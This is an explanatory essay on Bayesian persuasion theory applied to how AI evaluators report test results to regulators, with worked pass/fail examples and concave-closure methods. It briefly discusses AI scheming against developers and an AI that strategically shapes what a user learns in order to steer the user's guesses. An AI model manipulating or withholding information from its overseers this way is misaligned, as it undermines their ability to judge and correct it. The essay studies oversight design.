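# How AI evaluators should report test results to regulators: Bayesian persuasion, nonlinear payoffs, randomised reports and the limits of pass/fail

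## Evaluators, regulators and the choice of a reporting rule

Bayesian persuasion is a branch of economic theory about a sender who chooses what information a receiver will have when making a decision. The sender cares about the decision but cannot make it. The receiver knows what the sender is doing and draws the correct conclusion from the information. Economists have worked out when the sender benefits from this control and how the sender can best release the information.

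Testing of advanced AI can have the same structure. An evaluator, an outside body that tests a new AI model, reports to a regulator, who decides whether the developer may release it. Before the tests start, somebody has to decide whether the report will contain only a "pass" or "fail", a score, or a full record of the results. The theory provides a way to compute the best choice for the evaluator, and the same computation shows what the regulator can expect to learn.

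### Who tests and who reads

Two of the main private evaluators in late 2026 are METR, a nonprofit, and Apollo Research, which concentrates on scheming, where AI models covertly work against their developers. METR says it takes no funding from the leading AI companies, but critics point to personal ties between its staff and those companies, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026). In November, METR, Apollo and two other organisations signed agreements with OpenAI to assess its work from the inside. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judged the terms weaker than what OpenAI's chief executive had pledged. Government evaluators include Britain's AI Security Institute, a directorate of the science and technology ministry, which examines models before release but cannot legally require developers to provide them. *Britain's AI Assurance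 Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes a 17-day gap in the institute's access after the White House asked developers to hold new models back. The American counterpart, CAISSI, is part of the Commerce Department. It has stopped publishing its research, and its staff now report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

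The most important readers of evaluators' reports are ministers and officials. The British institute briefed the Prime Minister on AI risks in a letter, which he then asked it to publish, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). In the United States, the tests are voluntary. When the White House settled their details in August, an official did not say how the government would report the results (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026), and the framework remained unpublished, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The regulator in the theory reads a report and then allows or refuses release, which is more power than anyone has under these voluntary arrangements. Even so, the form of the report is still an open question. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded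 Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify developers' safety claims and report publicly, which comes close to a pass/fail verdict on each claim.

### The game in symbols

The state, ω, is the truth about the AI model's safety, as the most informative feasible test would show it. In the simplest version, the state is either "safe enough" or "not safe enough", so any belief about it is a single number μ, the probability that the model is safe enough. The evaluator and the regulator start with the same prior belief, μ₀, and neither yet knows the state.

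The evaluator moves first and picks a reporting rule, π. The rule is a table of probabilities: for each state ω and each possible message m, π(m | ω) is the chance that the report will carry m when the state is ω. (Economists call the whole table a "signal", which is easy to confuse with a single message.) The regulator sees the table, and the theory takes for granted that the evaluator will stick to it. Then the tests run, a message arrives, and the regulator moves from the prior to a posterior by Bayes' rule:

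μ(m) = π(m | safe) · μ₀ / [ π(m | safe) · μ₀ + π(m | unsafe) · (1 − μ₀) ]

The numerator is the probability that the model is safe enough and the report carries m. The denominator is the probability that the report carries m.

Last, the regulator takes the action a that maximises its expected payoff u(a, ω) under the posterior, and the evaluator receives its own payoff v(a, ω). If the regulator can only allow or refuse release, and prefers to allow it only when the model is safe, it allows release when μ(m) is at least some approval threshold t. The evaluator cannot pay or threaten the regulator, so it can influence the decision only through the information it provides.

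As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the prior probability that a model is safe is 0.5. The reporting rule gives "pass" to a safe model with probability 0.9 and to an unsafe one with probability 0.3, and otherwise gives "fail". Of 100 such models, 50 are safe and 45 of those pass, while 15 of the 50 unsafe models also pass. After "pass", the regulator therefore believes the model is safe with probability 45/60 = 0.75. The 40 models that fail include 5 safe ones, so after "fail" the probability is 5/40 = 0.125. A regulator with a threshold of 0.7 will allow release after "pass" and refuse it after "fail". One with a threshold of 0.8 will refuse release after either message, so the report has no effect on its decision.

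### Choosing a report means choosing a blur

An honest evaluator that passes three in ten unsafe models would ordinarily do so because it uses a shorter test, which misses 30 percent of the unsafe models that the full battery would catch and wrongly fails 10 percent of the safe ones. The evaluator could produce the same error rates by running the full battery, learning whether each model is safe, and then drawing lots to decide which unsafe models pass and which safe models fail. A regulator who sees only the message and knows the error rates has no reason to treat the two cases differently, because each message leads to the same posterior in both.

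This equivalence is the reason for defining the state as the outcome of the best feasible test. The regulator ultimately cares whether the released model will do harm, which no test settles. But if the best test returns a score of 82, the regulator can calculate the expected payoff from each action given that score and use it in place of the payoff that depends on the unknown harm. The evaluator can't report anything more informative than the score itself, so every feasible report is either the exact score or a less informative version of it, such as "above 70" or, at the extreme, silence. In choosing a reporting rule, the evaluator chooses how much information about the score to withhold, and for which scores.

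The construction has two conditions. First, "the best test" has to mean all the tests the evaluator could run, taken together. This is because a test of hacking skill is not a blurred version of a test for deception, but each is a blurred version of the two combined. Second, information has to be free, or an evaluator might skip a test to save money.

"Safe enough" now means that the best available test would clear the model, and that test may be poor. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that outsiders until recently often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Such a test comes too late for dangers that arise while the developer is using the model internally, and it reveals little about the developer's own controls. Better access for evaluators would make the state more informative. A reporting rule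 only governs how much of the state reaches the regulator, so even full disclosure can't make up for a weak test.

### What a report can do to beliefs

In the worked update, the regulator's posterior that the model is safe is 0.75 with probability 0.6 and 0.125 with probability 0.4. The average is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5, which is the prior. The average posterior always equals the prior, because the probability of a message times the posterior after it is the probability that the message arrives and the model is safe. Summing this over all the messages gives the probability that the model is safe. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, the paper that gave the field its name, call a distribution of posteriors with this property "Bayes plausible".

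The property rules out a report that can only reassure. If "pass" raises the regulator's belief, some other message must lower it, and the evaluator must sometimes send that message. If the effect of the bad message on the regulator's belief is held fixed, then the more often the evaluator sends good news, the less that news raises the regulator's belief.

More surprising is that nothing else constrains the evaluator. Take any list of posteriors, with a probability attached to each, and suppose that they average to the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that some reporting rule produces exactly that list, and they give the recipe. Write τ(m) for the probability the evaluator wants message m to have, and μₘ(ω) for the probability the regulator should then assign to state ω. The rule is

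π(m | ω) = μₘ(ω) · τ(m) / μ₀(ω)

Suppose the prior is again 0.5, and the evaluator wants the regulator's posterior probability that the model is safe to be 0.8 four times in ten and 0.3 six times in ten. The average is 0.32 + 0.18 = 0.5, so the plan is admissible. Under the recipe, a safe model gets the good message with probability 0.8 × 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.64, and an unsafe model gets it with probability 0.2 × 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.16. The posterior after the good message is then 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.16) = 0.8, as intended. The bad message has probability 0.36 for a safe model and 0.84 for an unsafe one. The probabilities for each type of model add up to 1 because the posteriors average to the prior. If the evaluator wanted posteriors of 0.8 and 0.6, no table would work, because no weighted average of the two equals 0.5.

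An evaluator can therefore decide first how to spread the regulator's belief around the prior, and then work out the test protocol and wording. The spread it prefers depends on how its payoff changes with the regulator's belief.

### Persuasion without lying

Kamenica and Gentzkow introduce the theory with a prosecutor and a judge. The judge initially believes the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3 and will convict if that probability rises to 0.5 or above. The prosecutor always wants a conviction. He chooses what to investigate (which witnesses to call, which forensic tests to order), but the law requires him to report everything he finds. His best investigation incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60 percent of defendants, despite knowing that 70 percent are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get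 convictions.

The prosecutor does not lie. The judge correctly infers from each incriminating finding that the probability of guilt is exactly one half. Lying would mean announcing one table of probabilities and following another, which the theory rules out by assumption.

In the AI version of the prosecutor example, an evaluator replaces the prosecutor, "safe enough" replaces "guilty", and release replaces conviction. Suppose the evaluator gains from approval whether or not the model is safe enough, and nothing commits it to a reporting rule. It learns the state and can then say anything without penalty, which economists call cheap talk. It would say "pass" every time, so the word would carry no information, the regulator's probability that the model is safe enough would stay at 0.3, and the regulator would approve no model. Cheap talk can convey information when the two parties' interests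 overlap, but here they do not overlap enough.

With voluntary disclosure of hard evidence, by contrast, the evaluator holds results that the regulator can verify, and it may withhold them but cannot forge them. Even an evaluator that always wants the regulator to think the score is high can end up revealing bad results. Suppose scores of 90, 60 and 30 are equally likely. If evaluators stayed silent whatever their score, the regulator would take silence to mean 60 on average, so an evaluator with a 90 would disclose it. Silence would then mean 60 or 30, an average of 45, so an evaluator with a 60 would disclose it too. The regulator would then know that silence means 30. This argument requires the regulator to be sure that the evaluator has a result. If the test might never have been run, the evaluator could be silent because it has nothing to report, and some scores can stay hidden. When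 every score is revealed, as would happen in the example with a prior of 0.3, the regulator learns the state and approves 30 percent of models.

With the same preferences, evidence, prior and threshold, the evaluator gets none of its models approved under cheap talk, 30 percent under disclosure and 60 percent under persuasion. The three cases differ only in what the evaluator can commit to. To gain the extra 30 points under persuasion, it must be able to promise a partly uninformative report and have the regulator believe the promise. That is a lot to ask of an organisation that knows the result before it writes the report.

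### Where the theory comes from

The mathematics of Bayesian persuasion is older than the name. In a 1995 work that Kamenica and Gentzkow cite, Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied two players who repeat the same game forever, where one player's gain is the other's loss and only one of them knows which game it is. The informed player's moves reveal what that player knows. Because the game never ends, the opening moves don't affect the long-run average payoff except through what they reveal, so the informed player's problem is how much to reveal. Kamenica and Gentzkow applied the same mathematics to a single decision with almost any payoffs, using lobbyists who fund studies and sellers who offer free trials as examples. Economists have since used the theory to study bank stress tests and the grades that schools show to employers, both of which look a lot like AI evaluation.

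The idea reached AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, through a question on the forum LessWrong. In *Bayesian Persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2022), an economist new to the field, asked whether the theory could help people learn from AI systems that might also manipulate them. The two replies were sceptical. Charlie Steiner pointed out that an AI might get its judge to do something other than update by Bayes' rule. Eric Neyman observed that designers choose an AI's reward, so they could penalise it for withholding information. He thought the harder problem was getting it to tell the truth, which the theory assumes. He also doubted that anyone could list the possible states of the world in advance.

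Neyman's objections are much weaker when the sender is an evaluator, because a regulator can't choose an evaluator's preferences and the possible results of a fixed set of tests are few enough to list. Steiner's concern that the receiver may not update as the theory requires also applies to regulators.

More recent work has kept the AI as the sender. In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026), the AI sees a string of ones and zeros and a human user tries to guess it. The user scores a point for each correct digit, while the AI's payoff is the number of digits the user guesses to be 1. Yachbes and Tardos prove that when the AI chooses the reporting rule that is best for itself, the user scores at most one and a half times what guessing from the prior would earn, and no more than that baseline if the digits are statistically independent. This problem differs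 from the evaluator's because the misaligned party is the AI, no third party stands between the AI and the user, and nobody is asking for permission to release anything.

None of these works has a third-party evaluator as its sender and a regulator as its receiver. The results that bear on AI evaluation come from economics. The theorems hold for any sender and receiver that meet their assumptions, so applying them here requires an argument that a body like METR or the British institute, and the officials who read its reports, meet those assumptions.

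## The pass/fail benchmark: two states, two decisions

Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor faces the simplest problem in Bayesian persuasion, with two states, two decisions, and a sender who wants the same decision in both states. We can solve it by counting defendants, and the same solution applies to an AI evaluator with different numbers.

### Why the prosecutor stops at 60 percent

The judge gets a payoff of 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so she convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. An investigation that always uncovered the truth would produce 30 convictions, and the judge would be certain of guilt each time, though she needs only even odds. The prosecutor can therefore choose an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones, or three in seven. An incriminated defendant is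 then as likely to be guilty as innocent, so the judge convicts all 60. If the investigation incriminated 31 innocent defendants, the probability that an incriminated defendant was guilty would be 30/61, just under a half, and the judge would acquit everybody.

No other investigation produces more convictions. The judge convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so at least half of the people she convicts must be guilty. With 30 guilty defendants, there can be at most 60 convictions. The same argument shows that, for any prior μ₀ below the threshold t, the sender gets its preferred decision with probability at most μ₀/t.

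Extra messages don't help the prosecutor either. If two findings both lead to conviction, the prosecutor can merge them into one and the judge will still convict. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that in their basic model a sender never needs more messages than the receiver has decisions, so "pass" and "fail" are enough when there are two decisions.

### From the courtroom to the release decision

Some evaluators may have a similar reason to want one outcome. Under several recent American proposals, private organisations would certify AI developers against safety goals set by the state. Developers would typically select and pay their certifiers, as AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates evaluators that depend on revenue from the companies they test, and compares them with credit-rating agencies before 2008, when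 issuers paid for their own ratings.

The regulator's threshold depends on how it weighs the two possible mistakes. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model leaves the regulator worse off by L than refusing it would, and that releasing a safe model leaves it better off by G. Release is worthwhile when μG is at least (1 − μ)L, which gives the formula in Rosenthal (2025), in *Data-Driven Persuasion*:

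t = L / (L + G)

The judge considers both errors equally bad, so her threshold is 0.5. A regulator that considers a harmful release nine times as bad as a needless refusal has a threshold of 0.9.

As an illustration, give that regulator a prior of 0.6 that the model is safe, and let the evaluator gain 1 from every approval. Without a report, the regulator refuses every model. The evaluator has two numbers to choose: the probability that a safe model passes, p_safe, and the probability that an unsafe one does, p_unsafe. The regulator will approve after "pass" only if the expected benefit from the safe models that pass covers the expected harm from the unsafe ones:

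0.6 · p_safe · 1 ≥ 0.4 · p_unsafe · 9

This simplifies to p_unsafe ≤ p_safe / 6. Within that limit, the evaluator maximises the probability of approval, 0.6 · p_safe + 0.4 · p_unsafe. Raising p_safe increases this probability and also raises the limit on p_unsafe, so the evaluator sets p_safe to 1 and p_unsafe to 1/6.

Out of 90 models, all 54 safe ones pass, and so do 6 of the 36 unsafe ones. A model that passes is therefore safe with probability 54/60, or exactly 0.9. The regulator approves all 60 models that pass, which is two thirds of the total. Under full disclosure it would approve only the 54 safe ones, or three fifths. The six extra approvals all go to unsafe models, and their expected harm cancels the regulator's whole benefit from the report.

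This evaluator gains much less from persuasion than the prosecutor does, because the regulator's demanding threshold allows few unsafe models among the passes. The best rule multiplies the rate under full disclosure by 1/t, which is 2 for the judge and 1.11 for the regulator.

A higher prior leaves more room. In general, the best rule passes unsafe models with probability

p_unsafe = μ₀(1 − t) / [t(1 − μ₀)]

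This evaluator stops a smaller share of unsafe models when the regulator expects models to be safer. With the threshold still at 0.9, it passes one in 21 unsafe models at a prior of 0.3 and four in nine at a prior of 0.8. At a prior of 0.9 it passes all of them, because the regulator would approve without any report.

In the benchmark, "pass" is only a label for a message, and it means the probability that follows from the reporting rule. Outside the theory, the word could easily suggest more than the tests can support. Britain's AISI has called the science "too nascent" for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe.

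### An evaluator that wants to block

An evaluator might instead prefer refusals, perhaps because it expects blame for any harmful release and none for a needless delay. Suppose the prior is 0.95, the threshold is still 0.9, and the regulator blocks release when indifferent. The regulator would then release every model if it had no report, and block 5 percent of them under full disclosure.

The cautious evaluator wants to raise the alarm as often as it can while keeping the regulator's belief that the model is safe, after an alarm, at or below 0.9. Out of 100 models, it can raise the alarm for all 5 unsafe ones and for 45 of the 95 safe ones, which means raising it for a safe model with a probability of about 0.47. A model that gets an alarm is then safe with probability 45/50, or exactly 0.9. The regulator therefore blocks half of all models, although only one in twenty is unsafe.

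Here the best rule multiplies the full-disclosure rate by 1/(1 − t) = 10. A threshold of 0.9 therefore protects the regulator fairly well against an evaluator that wants approvals, but very poorly against one that wants refusals. With the same regulator and prior of 0.95, an evaluator that wants approvals would reveal nothing, and the regulator would release every model.

Rosenthal illustrates this contrast in a courtroom, with a "zealous" district attorney who seeks convictions and a "reluctant" one who seeks acquittals. An outsider knows only that the court convicts 40 percent of defendants. If the attorneys were zealous, half of the convicted defendants and none of the acquitted ones were guilty, so 20 percent were guilty overall. If the attorneys were reluctant, all of the convicted defendants and half of the acquitted ones were guilty, so 70 percent were guilty overall. The same calculation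 with a threshold of 0.9 and an approval rate of two thirds gives a share of safe models between 60 and 97 percent. A published approval rate is therefore weak evidence of the models' safety unless the reader also knows what the evaluator wanted.

### What the best rules have in common

In all three examples, the message the sender likes least is conclusive. Acquitted defendants are certainly innocent, models that fail are certainly unsafe, and models that raise no alarm are certainly safe. The other message leaves the receiver indifferent between the two decisions. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove versions of both properties for many states and decisions, although indifference requires a mild condition on the sender's payoffs.

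"Fail" must be conclusive because, if a few safe models failed, the evaluator could pass them instead. That would add approvals and make "pass" more credible, so the evaluator could pass more unsafe models as well. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the example of a car salesman who admits to some customers that a car is not for them, which makes the remaining customers more willing to buy.

A similar argument shows why a "pass" under the best rule leaves the regulator indifferent between approving and rejecting. If "pass" meant that a model was safe with probability 0.95, the evaluator could pass more unsafe models without losing any approvals. The earlier rule, which passes 90 percent of safe models and 30 percent of unsafe ones, has neither property, because it fails some safe models and its "pass" is more convincing than the 0.7 threshold requires. It therefore wins 60 approvals per 100 models,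 while the best rule would win 71.

Under the best rule, the evaluator never wants to test further. After "fail", there is nothing left to learn. After "pass", another good result would gain it nothing, and a bad one would lose the approval it already has. The regulator, however, would want more testing after "pass", because it is indifferent between approving and rejecting, and even slightly more evidence could improve its decision.

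Because the regulator is exactly indifferent, it also matters how it breaks ties. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that ties go the sender's way, and *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) notes that in equilibrium they must. If the regulator refused release at exactly 0.9, the approval-seeking evaluator would have no best rule, because it could always get closer to 0.9, by aiming for 0.901, then 0.9001, and so on. For the same reason, the cautious evaluator needs the regulator to block release when indifferent.

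### Where the payoff is linear and where it jumps

The evaluator's expected payoff in the benchmark is linear only in the sense that it is proportional to the probability of approval. The size of the gain from approval therefore doesn't affect the evaluator's choice of rule. An evaluator that earns a million dollars from each approval chooses the same one-in-six rule as one that earns a dollar. Reducing the fee doesn't change the rule unless it removes the preference for approval altogether.

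The word "linear" also describes the method of calculation. In *Information Design*, Bergemann and Morris (2019) use a linear programme to solve a version of the benchmark in which a government persuades a firm to invest. The quantity to maximise and the constraints are both linear in the probabilities that make up the rule. This is true for any payoffs, so this sense of "linear" does not distinguish the benchmark from harder cases.

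The evaluator's payoff is 0 if the regulator's belief is below 0.9 and 1 if it is 0.9 or higher. Persuasion works because of this jump. Suppose the regulator instead allowed release to a share of users equal to its belief, so that a belief of 0.6 opened the model to 60 percent of them, and the evaluator earned money in proportion. The evaluator's payoff would then be a straight line in the belief. Because the average posterior always equals the prior, every report would earn the evaluator 0.6 on average, and it would have no reason to prefer one to another.

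When the payoff is a step, a report that lowers the regulator's belief from 0.6 to 0 doesn't reduce the evaluator's payoff, because the regulator would have refused at 0.6 anyway. A report that raises the belief to 0.9 gets the approval. The best payoff is two thirds, which is the height at 0.6 of the straight line from the origin to the edge of the step. This line is part of the payoff curve's concave closure.

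### What the benchmark takes for granted

The one-in-six rule depends on a number of assumptions, and several of them fit AI evaluation badly.

- There are only two states. Actual tests return scores, often on several dangers at once, and two models that both count as "safe enough" may differ a good deal.

- The regulator can only approve or refuse. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes regulators that could also require more tests, additional safeguards or further training of the model.

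- The evaluator's gain from approval is fixed. An evaluator that loses its reputation when a model it passed causes a disaster has a different payoff.

- Every reporting rule is feasible, and the best test is good enough to matter. If even a clean result on the best test left the regulator's belief below 0.9, no report could win approval. Gan and Li (2026), in *Screening for Choice Sets*, study a sender who privately knows which tests are possible and can conceal some of them from the receiver.

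- The evaluator follows the rule it announced. Prosecutors have legal help with this: under the Supreme Court's decision in *Brady v. Maryland*, they must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and they will gladly volunteer the rest.

- The evaluator and the regulator share a prior, and the evaluator knows it. The best rule leaves no margin for error here. If the regulator's prior were 0.59 instead of 0.6, "pass" would raise its belief only to 0.896, and approvals would fall from two thirds to zero. Rosenthal's solution for two states is to design the rule for the lowest prior consistent with the receiver's past decisions. A prosecutor who has seen only the 40 percent conviction rate should assume that 20 percent of defendants are guilty and incriminate a quarter of the innocent ones, which guarantees at least 40 percent again.

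- The regulator updates by Bayes' rule and has no other source of information. In Bergemann and Morris's example, the firm gains 0.55 from investing in the good state and loses 1 in the bad state, and the states are equally likely. The government can get an uninformed firm to invest 55 percent of the time in the bad state. If the firm has a signal of its own that is right 80 percent of the time, the figure falls to 31 percent. A signal that is right only 60 percent of the time makes no difference, because it is too weak to change what the firm would do by itself.

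- Each model gets one report. If a developer could submit an unsafe model twice, with an independent one-in-six chance each time, and show the regulator only the better result, "pass" would mean a probability of 0.83 and the regulator would refuse. Selective submission does happen: *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* cites Meta's private testing of 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, before it released Llama 4.

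## Finding the best report from the payoff curve

Counting models was enough to solve the benchmark because the evaluator's payoff had only two values. If the payoff rises gradually or in several steps with the regulator's belief, the evaluator has no single threshold to aim for, but it can still find its best report by graphing its payoff against that belief.

### The drawing

The payoff curve, v(μ), gives the evaluator's expected payoff when the regulator believes the model is safe with probability μ. Kamenica points out that this belief affects the payoff in two ways. It determines what the regulator does, and it is the actual share of safe models among those given the same message. That share matters to an evaluator that cares how released models turn out.

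1. Plot v(μ) for every belief from 0 to 1.
2. Draw the concave closure, V(μ). It has the shape of a string pulled tight over the top of the curve from one end to the other. Where the curve bulges upwards, the string lies on it. Where the curve dips or jumps, the string crosses the gap in a straight line.
3. Read off the height of the string at the prior. This is the best payoff that any report can give.
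4. If the string touches the curve at the prior, the evaluator can do no better than silence. Otherwise, follow the straight stretch in both directions until it meets the curve, at a low belief l and a high belief h. These are the posteriors that the best report produces.
5. The posteriors must average to the prior, so h has to arise with probability τ(h) = (μ₀ − l)/(h − l), and l the rest of the time. The recipe π(m | ω) = μₘ(ω) · τ(m) / μ₀(ω) then gives the reporting rule.

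For Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, the curve is 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 for beliefs of 0.5 or more. The string rises in a straight line from the origin to a height of 1 at 0.5, then runs flat. Its height at the prior of 0.3 is 0.6. The sloped part meets the curve at 0 and 0.5, so the recipe gives the same investigation as counting defendants did.

Economists call this method concavification. Aumann and Maschler developed it between 1966 and 1968 for the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. As Kamenica recounts, the worry was that American tactics at a series of arms control conferences might show the Russians what weapons the United States had.

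Mathematicians also use "concavify" in another sense. Connell and Rasmusen (2017), in *Concavifying the Quasiconcave*, ask which quasiconcave functions (on a line, those that never fall and then rise again) become concave after a monotonic relabelling of their values. Relabelling can turn any smoothly rising payoff curve into a straight line, but it would give wrong answers here because it changes how the evaluator ranks gambles over the regulator's beliefs, and a report is such a gamble. The concave closure avoids this problem because it leaves the payoffs unchanged.

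### Why the string gives the right answer

The expected payoff of a report with two messages is a weighted average of two heights on the curve, and the same weights average the two beliefs to the prior. The payoff is therefore the height at the prior of the straight line joining the two points. *Feedback Design in the Shadow of Strategic Communication* (2026) describes it this way when applying the method to feedback. The evaluator wants the line that is highest at the prior. It remains to prove that no report, with any number of messages, can give a payoff above that height, and that some report reaches it.

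Suppose a report leads to posteriors μ₁, μ₂ and so on, with probabilities τ₁, τ₂ and so on. Its payoff is the sum of the terms τᵢ v(μᵢ). The string is nowhere below the curve, so replacing v with V can't make this sum smaller. And because V is concave, the average of its heights at several beliefs is at most its height at the average belief, which is the prior:

Σ τᵢ v(μᵢ) ≤ Σ τᵢ V(μᵢ) ≤ V(μ₀)

For the other half, let W(μ₀) be the best payoff that reports can achieve from a prior of μ₀. W is nowhere below v, because the evaluator can always stay silent. W is also concave. Suppose the prior lies between two beliefs a and b. The evaluator could run a preliminary test that moves the regulator to either a or b, then give whichever report is best from there. The two stages together amount to a single report, so W at the prior is at least the weighted average of W(a) and W(b). The closure V is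 by definition the smallest concave function that is nowhere below v, so W is at least V. We showed in the first half of the proof that W is at most V, so the two are equal.

The preliminary test exists because any set of posteriors that averages to the prior is feasible. Specialists in repeated games call this the "splitting lemma" (Forges, 2019, *Games with incomplete information*). The proof also requires ties to be broken in the evaluator's favour, as they were in the benchmark, because otherwise the curve would lack the upper end of each jump.

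### Convex, concave and straight curves

If the payoff curve is convex (it bends upwards, like μ²), a line joining any two of its points lies above the stretch between them. The line joining the points at 0 and 1 is the highest, so the evaluator does best with posteriors of 0 and 1, which is full disclosure. At a prior of 0.6, an evaluator with a payoff of μ² gets 0.6 from full disclosure and 0.36 from silence.

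If the curve is concave, like √μ, the string lies on the curve everywhere and silence is best. At the same prior, silence gives an expected payoff of 0.77, compared with 0.6 for full disclosure. If the curve is straight, every report gives the same expected payoff.

An evaluator that shares the regulator's goals always has a convex payoff curve. In the benchmark, the regulator gets 0 from refusing and μ − 9(1 − μ) from approving, and chooses whichever pays more. Each decision's payoff is a straight line in μ, and the maximum of several straight lines is convex. Reversing the sign makes the curve concave, so an evaluator with exactly opposed interests would reveal nothing.

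A straight line added to any payoff curve changes the payoff of every report by the same amount, and so leaves the choice of report alone. Kamenica and Gentzkow use this in an example with a lobbyist who can commission a study for a politician. The best policy for society is an unknown number ω, and the politician sets the policy equal to her expectation of ω. The lobbyist's ideal policy is αω + (1 − α)ω\*, where ω\* is an extreme position that the industry favours, and the lobbyist loses the square of the distance between the actual policy and this ideal. Once the square is expanded, only one term has an average that depends on the study:

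(2α − 1) × (the politician's expectation of ω)²

If α is above one half, the payoff is convex and the lobbyist commissions a fully revealing study. If α is below one half, the payoff is concave and the lobbyist commissions no study. At exactly one half, any study is as good as any other. The industry's favourite position, ω\*, has no effect on the choice. Kamenica and Gentzkow remark that industry-funded studies often seem slanted. In this example, slanting a study would not help the lobbyist if the politician is rational.

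Full disclosure can be optimal even if the payoff curve isn't convex. *The persuasion duality* (Dworczak and Kolotilin, 2024) gives exact conditions. With two states, full disclosure is optimal if and only if the curve never rises above the straight line between its two ends. Silence is optimal if and only if some straight line touches the curve at the prior and never falls below it. We therefore can't tell that silence is optimal from the curve's shape near the prior alone, because the curve may rise above the line farther away.

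When the regulator has a finite number of possible decisions, it is usually easy to tell whether the evaluator can gain from a report. The evaluator's payoff is linear in the belief as long as the decision stays the same, so the curve consists of straight pieces. The prior almost always falls inside one of these pieces, where the regulator is not indifferent between decisions. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the evaluator then gains from some report if, at some belief, the curve lies above the extension of that piece. In other words, there has to be something the evaluator could learn that it would want the regulator to know.

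The same drawing can take account of costly tests. *Bayesian Persuasion under Bias Management* (2026) subtracts a cost that is convex in the posterior from the payoff curve, then draws the concave closure of the difference. If the evaluator's payoff curve is straight and the cost is strictly convex, the difference is concave, so the evaluator does best by reporting nothing. If reports were free, it would be indifferent among them.

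### An S-shaped curve

As an illustration with invented numbers, take the payoff curve

v(μ) = 3μ² − 2μ³

The payoff curve starts flat at 0, is steepest at 0.5 and flattens again as it approaches 1. An evaluator that gains a payoff of 1 from approval would have this curve if it did not know the regulator's threshold and thought thresholds near 0.5 were more likely than thresholds near 0 or 1.

The curve is convex up to 0.5 and concave above it. The string runs straight from the origin to the point where it is tangent to the curve. At that point the slope of the string, v(μ)/μ = 3μ − 2μ², equals the slope of the curve, 6μ − 6μ². Solving gives μ = 0.75, where the height is about 0.844. Above 0.75 the string follows the curve.

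With a prior of 0.6, the posteriors are therefore 0 and 0.75. The higher one arises with probability 0.6/0.75 = 0.8. By the recipe, a safe model passes with probability 0.75 × 0.8 / 0.6 = 1 and an unsafe one with probability 0.25 × 0.8 / 0.4 = 0.5. Out of 100 models, all 60 safe ones pass and so do 20 of the 40 unsafe ones.

The evaluator's payoff is 0.8 × 0.844 = 0.675, compared with 0.648 from silence and 0.6 from full disclosure. Silence is not the best report, even though the prior lies on the concave part of the curve, because a "fail" moves the regulator's belief to 0, where the payoff curve is above the tangent drawn at 0.6.

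If the prior is below 0.75, the evaluator reports as it would in the benchmark with a known threshold of 0.75. If the prior is above 0.75, the evaluator says nothing. So a smooth payoff can lead to the same kind of pass/fail report as a payoff with a jump, but the cutoff comes from the shape of the curve and need not match the regulator's actual threshold.

The gain is much smaller than in the benchmark, where the evaluator raised its approval rate from zero to two thirds. But with the smooth curve, misjudging the regulator's prior does less harm. In the benchmark, an evaluator that took the prior to be 0.6 when it was 0.59 lost every approval. Here the same mistake lowers the regulator's belief after "pass" from 0.75 to 0.742 and the evaluator's payoff from 0.675 to 0.668.

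### A report with two inconclusive messages

In all the best reports so far, one message has left the regulator certain. A second invented curve removes this feature:

v(μ) = μ − (μ − 0.2)²(μ − 0.8)²

The first term is a straight line, so it doesn't affect the choice of report. The second is a penalty that is zero only at beliefs of 0.2 and 0.8. If the prior lies between these values, the evaluator can avoid the penalty with a report that always leaves the regulator with a posterior of 0.2 or 0.8.

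At a prior of 0.6, the report must produce a belief of 0.8 with probability (0.6 − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.2) = 2/3. The recipe then passes a safe model with probability 0.8 × (2/3) / 0.6 = 8/9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.2 × (2/3) / 0.4 = 1/3. Out of 90 models, 54 are safe, and 48 of these pass while 6 fail. Of the 36 unsafe models, 12 pass and 24 fail. A model that passes is therefore safe with probability 48/60 = 0.8, and one that fails is safe with probability 6/30 = 0.2.

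This evaluator deliberately fails one safe model in nine. In the benchmark that would have been a waste. Here, passing those models too would push the belief after "fail" towards 0, where the curve drops faster than the straight line. Kamenica and Gentzkow's theorem about conclusive bad news doesn't apply, because it concerns messages that lead to the sender's least favourite action. A "fail" that leaves the belief at 0.2 doesn't do that, since the evaluator's payoff would be lower still if the belief fell further.

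The choice of report makes little difference on this curve, where the payoff is 0.6 for the best report, 0.594 for silence and 0.574 for full disclosure. It matters more in an example that Forges works through, in which a receiver chooses among four actions. The sender's payoff curve has two peaks of height 1/2, at beliefs of 1/4 and 3/4, and falls to 0 at both ends and in the middle. At a prior of 1/2, silence and full disclosure both give a payoff of 0. Suppose instead that the report sends one message with probability 1/4 in the first state and 3/4 in the second, and otherwise sends the other message. Each message moves the receiver's belief to one of the peaks, so the payoff is always 1/2.

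### A price for each state

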